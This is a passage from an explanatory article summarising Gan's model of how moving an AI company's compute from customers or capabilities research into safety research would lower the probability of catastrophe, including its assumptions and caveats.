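Safety research adds to S, with diminishing returns. Half of the learning at the original 5% share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If safety's share is s, the company therefore learns at this multiple of its original speed:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Gan then imagines a regulator who lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have got from AI services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company moves compute at a constant rate, the share of compute serving customers falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety's share rises to about 15%. Nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36%, but the knowledge accumulates, and by month 18 the danger is about 43% lower than it would have been. Safety research then uses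 about 23% of the compute for both kinds of research, still less than the third that Bengio and colleagues want.

Spending more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In both cases, the extra research removes about half of H. The result is within one percentage point of that of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

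Gan says these numbers are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, which is more pessimistic than most researchers. The 25% is a lower figure for comparison. Gan also didn't measure how well safety research works, but derived a value for it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, but Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a 12-month pause.

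The model assumes that safety research reduces risk, so it can't serve as evidence that it does. If each month of research were half as productive, the constant shift in compute would lower the danger at month 18 by about 24% instead of 43%. The main scenario also assumes that safety work doesn't advance capabilities, that the danger ends after the 18 months of development, and that a regulator can see and control how the company uses its chips. A rival company is represented only by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late.

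The model is more useful for comparing whether to take compute from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay development. Taking it from research does, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when development ends. If customers can use all of that freed compute, taking from customers removes 0.084 of H for each unit of lost services, compared with 0.062 for taking from research. If they can use none of it, taking from research removes 0.111 and is the better choice.

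The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research. In Gan's calculations, once capabilities research uses more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that research releases. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that is capabilities research, a company like Anthropic should take the extra safety compute from capabilities research as well as from customers.
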